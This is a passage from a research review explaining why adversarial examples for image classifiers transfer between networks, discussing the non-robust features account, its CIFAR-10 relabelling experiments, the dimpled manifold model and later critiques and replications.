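Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one with a different design. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel call this the main problem their model leaves open. Explaining it is the strongest point of the account that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues give in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label, and fragile (they say "non-robust") if a small change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including fragile ones that people do not notice. If "guacamole" has fragile features of its own, an attacker can add them to a photograph of a cat.

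Their main experiment uses targeted attacks. They took CIFAR-10 training images, chose a wrong class for each and changed the image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class. They then labelled each altered image with the chosen class and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, nearly all the labels in this training set look wrong. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class were given the same wrong class. Guessing would give 10%. The changes that move an image towards a class must therefore contain patterns that also help to recognise real photographs of that class. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

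The dimpled manifold model gives another explanation for the two-class case. The attack moves every cat from just above the boundary to just below it, and every guacamole the opposite way, and the moved pictures are relabelled to match their new sides. A network trained on these pictures has to bend its boundary to pass between the old and new positions. This puts the boundary roughly where it was before, so the original cats are again on the cat side. The two explanations are compatible, since the fragile features could lie in the directions off the surface.

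Ilyas and colleagues also used their account to argue against explanations based on dimension alone. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a more robust network, although the images had the same number of coordinates as before. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, training on the rebuilt images raised robust accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2% for changes of up to 3/255 per coordinate. For changes of up to 8/255, it rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%, while adversarial training reached 61.6%.

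The account starts from natural images and does not assume that any class has a large volume. It predicts that a targeted attack can reach a chosen class if the network has learned fragile features for that class, but not how small the change can be.

### Are the fragile patterns real features?

The main criticism comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They trained models on datasets containing mainly fragile features, using ordinary classification and three methods that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in missing patches. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what each method had learned. On CIFAR-10, the fragile features retained only 31% of the accuracy obtained from the original images under the least favourable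 method, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

This weakens the claim that the patterns are a general property of the images, but it matters less for explaining attacks on ordinary classifiers, which can be fooled through a shortcut as easily as through a real feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of these patterns may arise because a network responds to a small but predictive part of something people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers.

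Crawford and colleagues tested how many targeted attacks use such shared patterns. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the altered image also changed the average output of four copies trained from different random starts. Among successful attacks of up to 3/255 per coordinate, 40% changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of the difference between real images of the two classes. At 5/255 this share was 15%, and at 8/255 it was 0.2%. Weak attacks therefore often exploit flaws of a single network, while stronger ones mostly exploit patterns that the copies share.

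They also designed attacks to fool one network while leaving the copies unaffected. With changes of up to 16/255, these attacks produced the chosen label for 98% of the test images. New networks trained on examples made this way did about as well as guessing on ordinary photographs, so the changes contained almost no useful patterns. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the original label for 86% of the altered test images, but for only 5% of those altered by ordinary targeted attacks. An attacker can therefore reach a chosen class without using its fragile features, so these features cannot fully explain targeted attacks.
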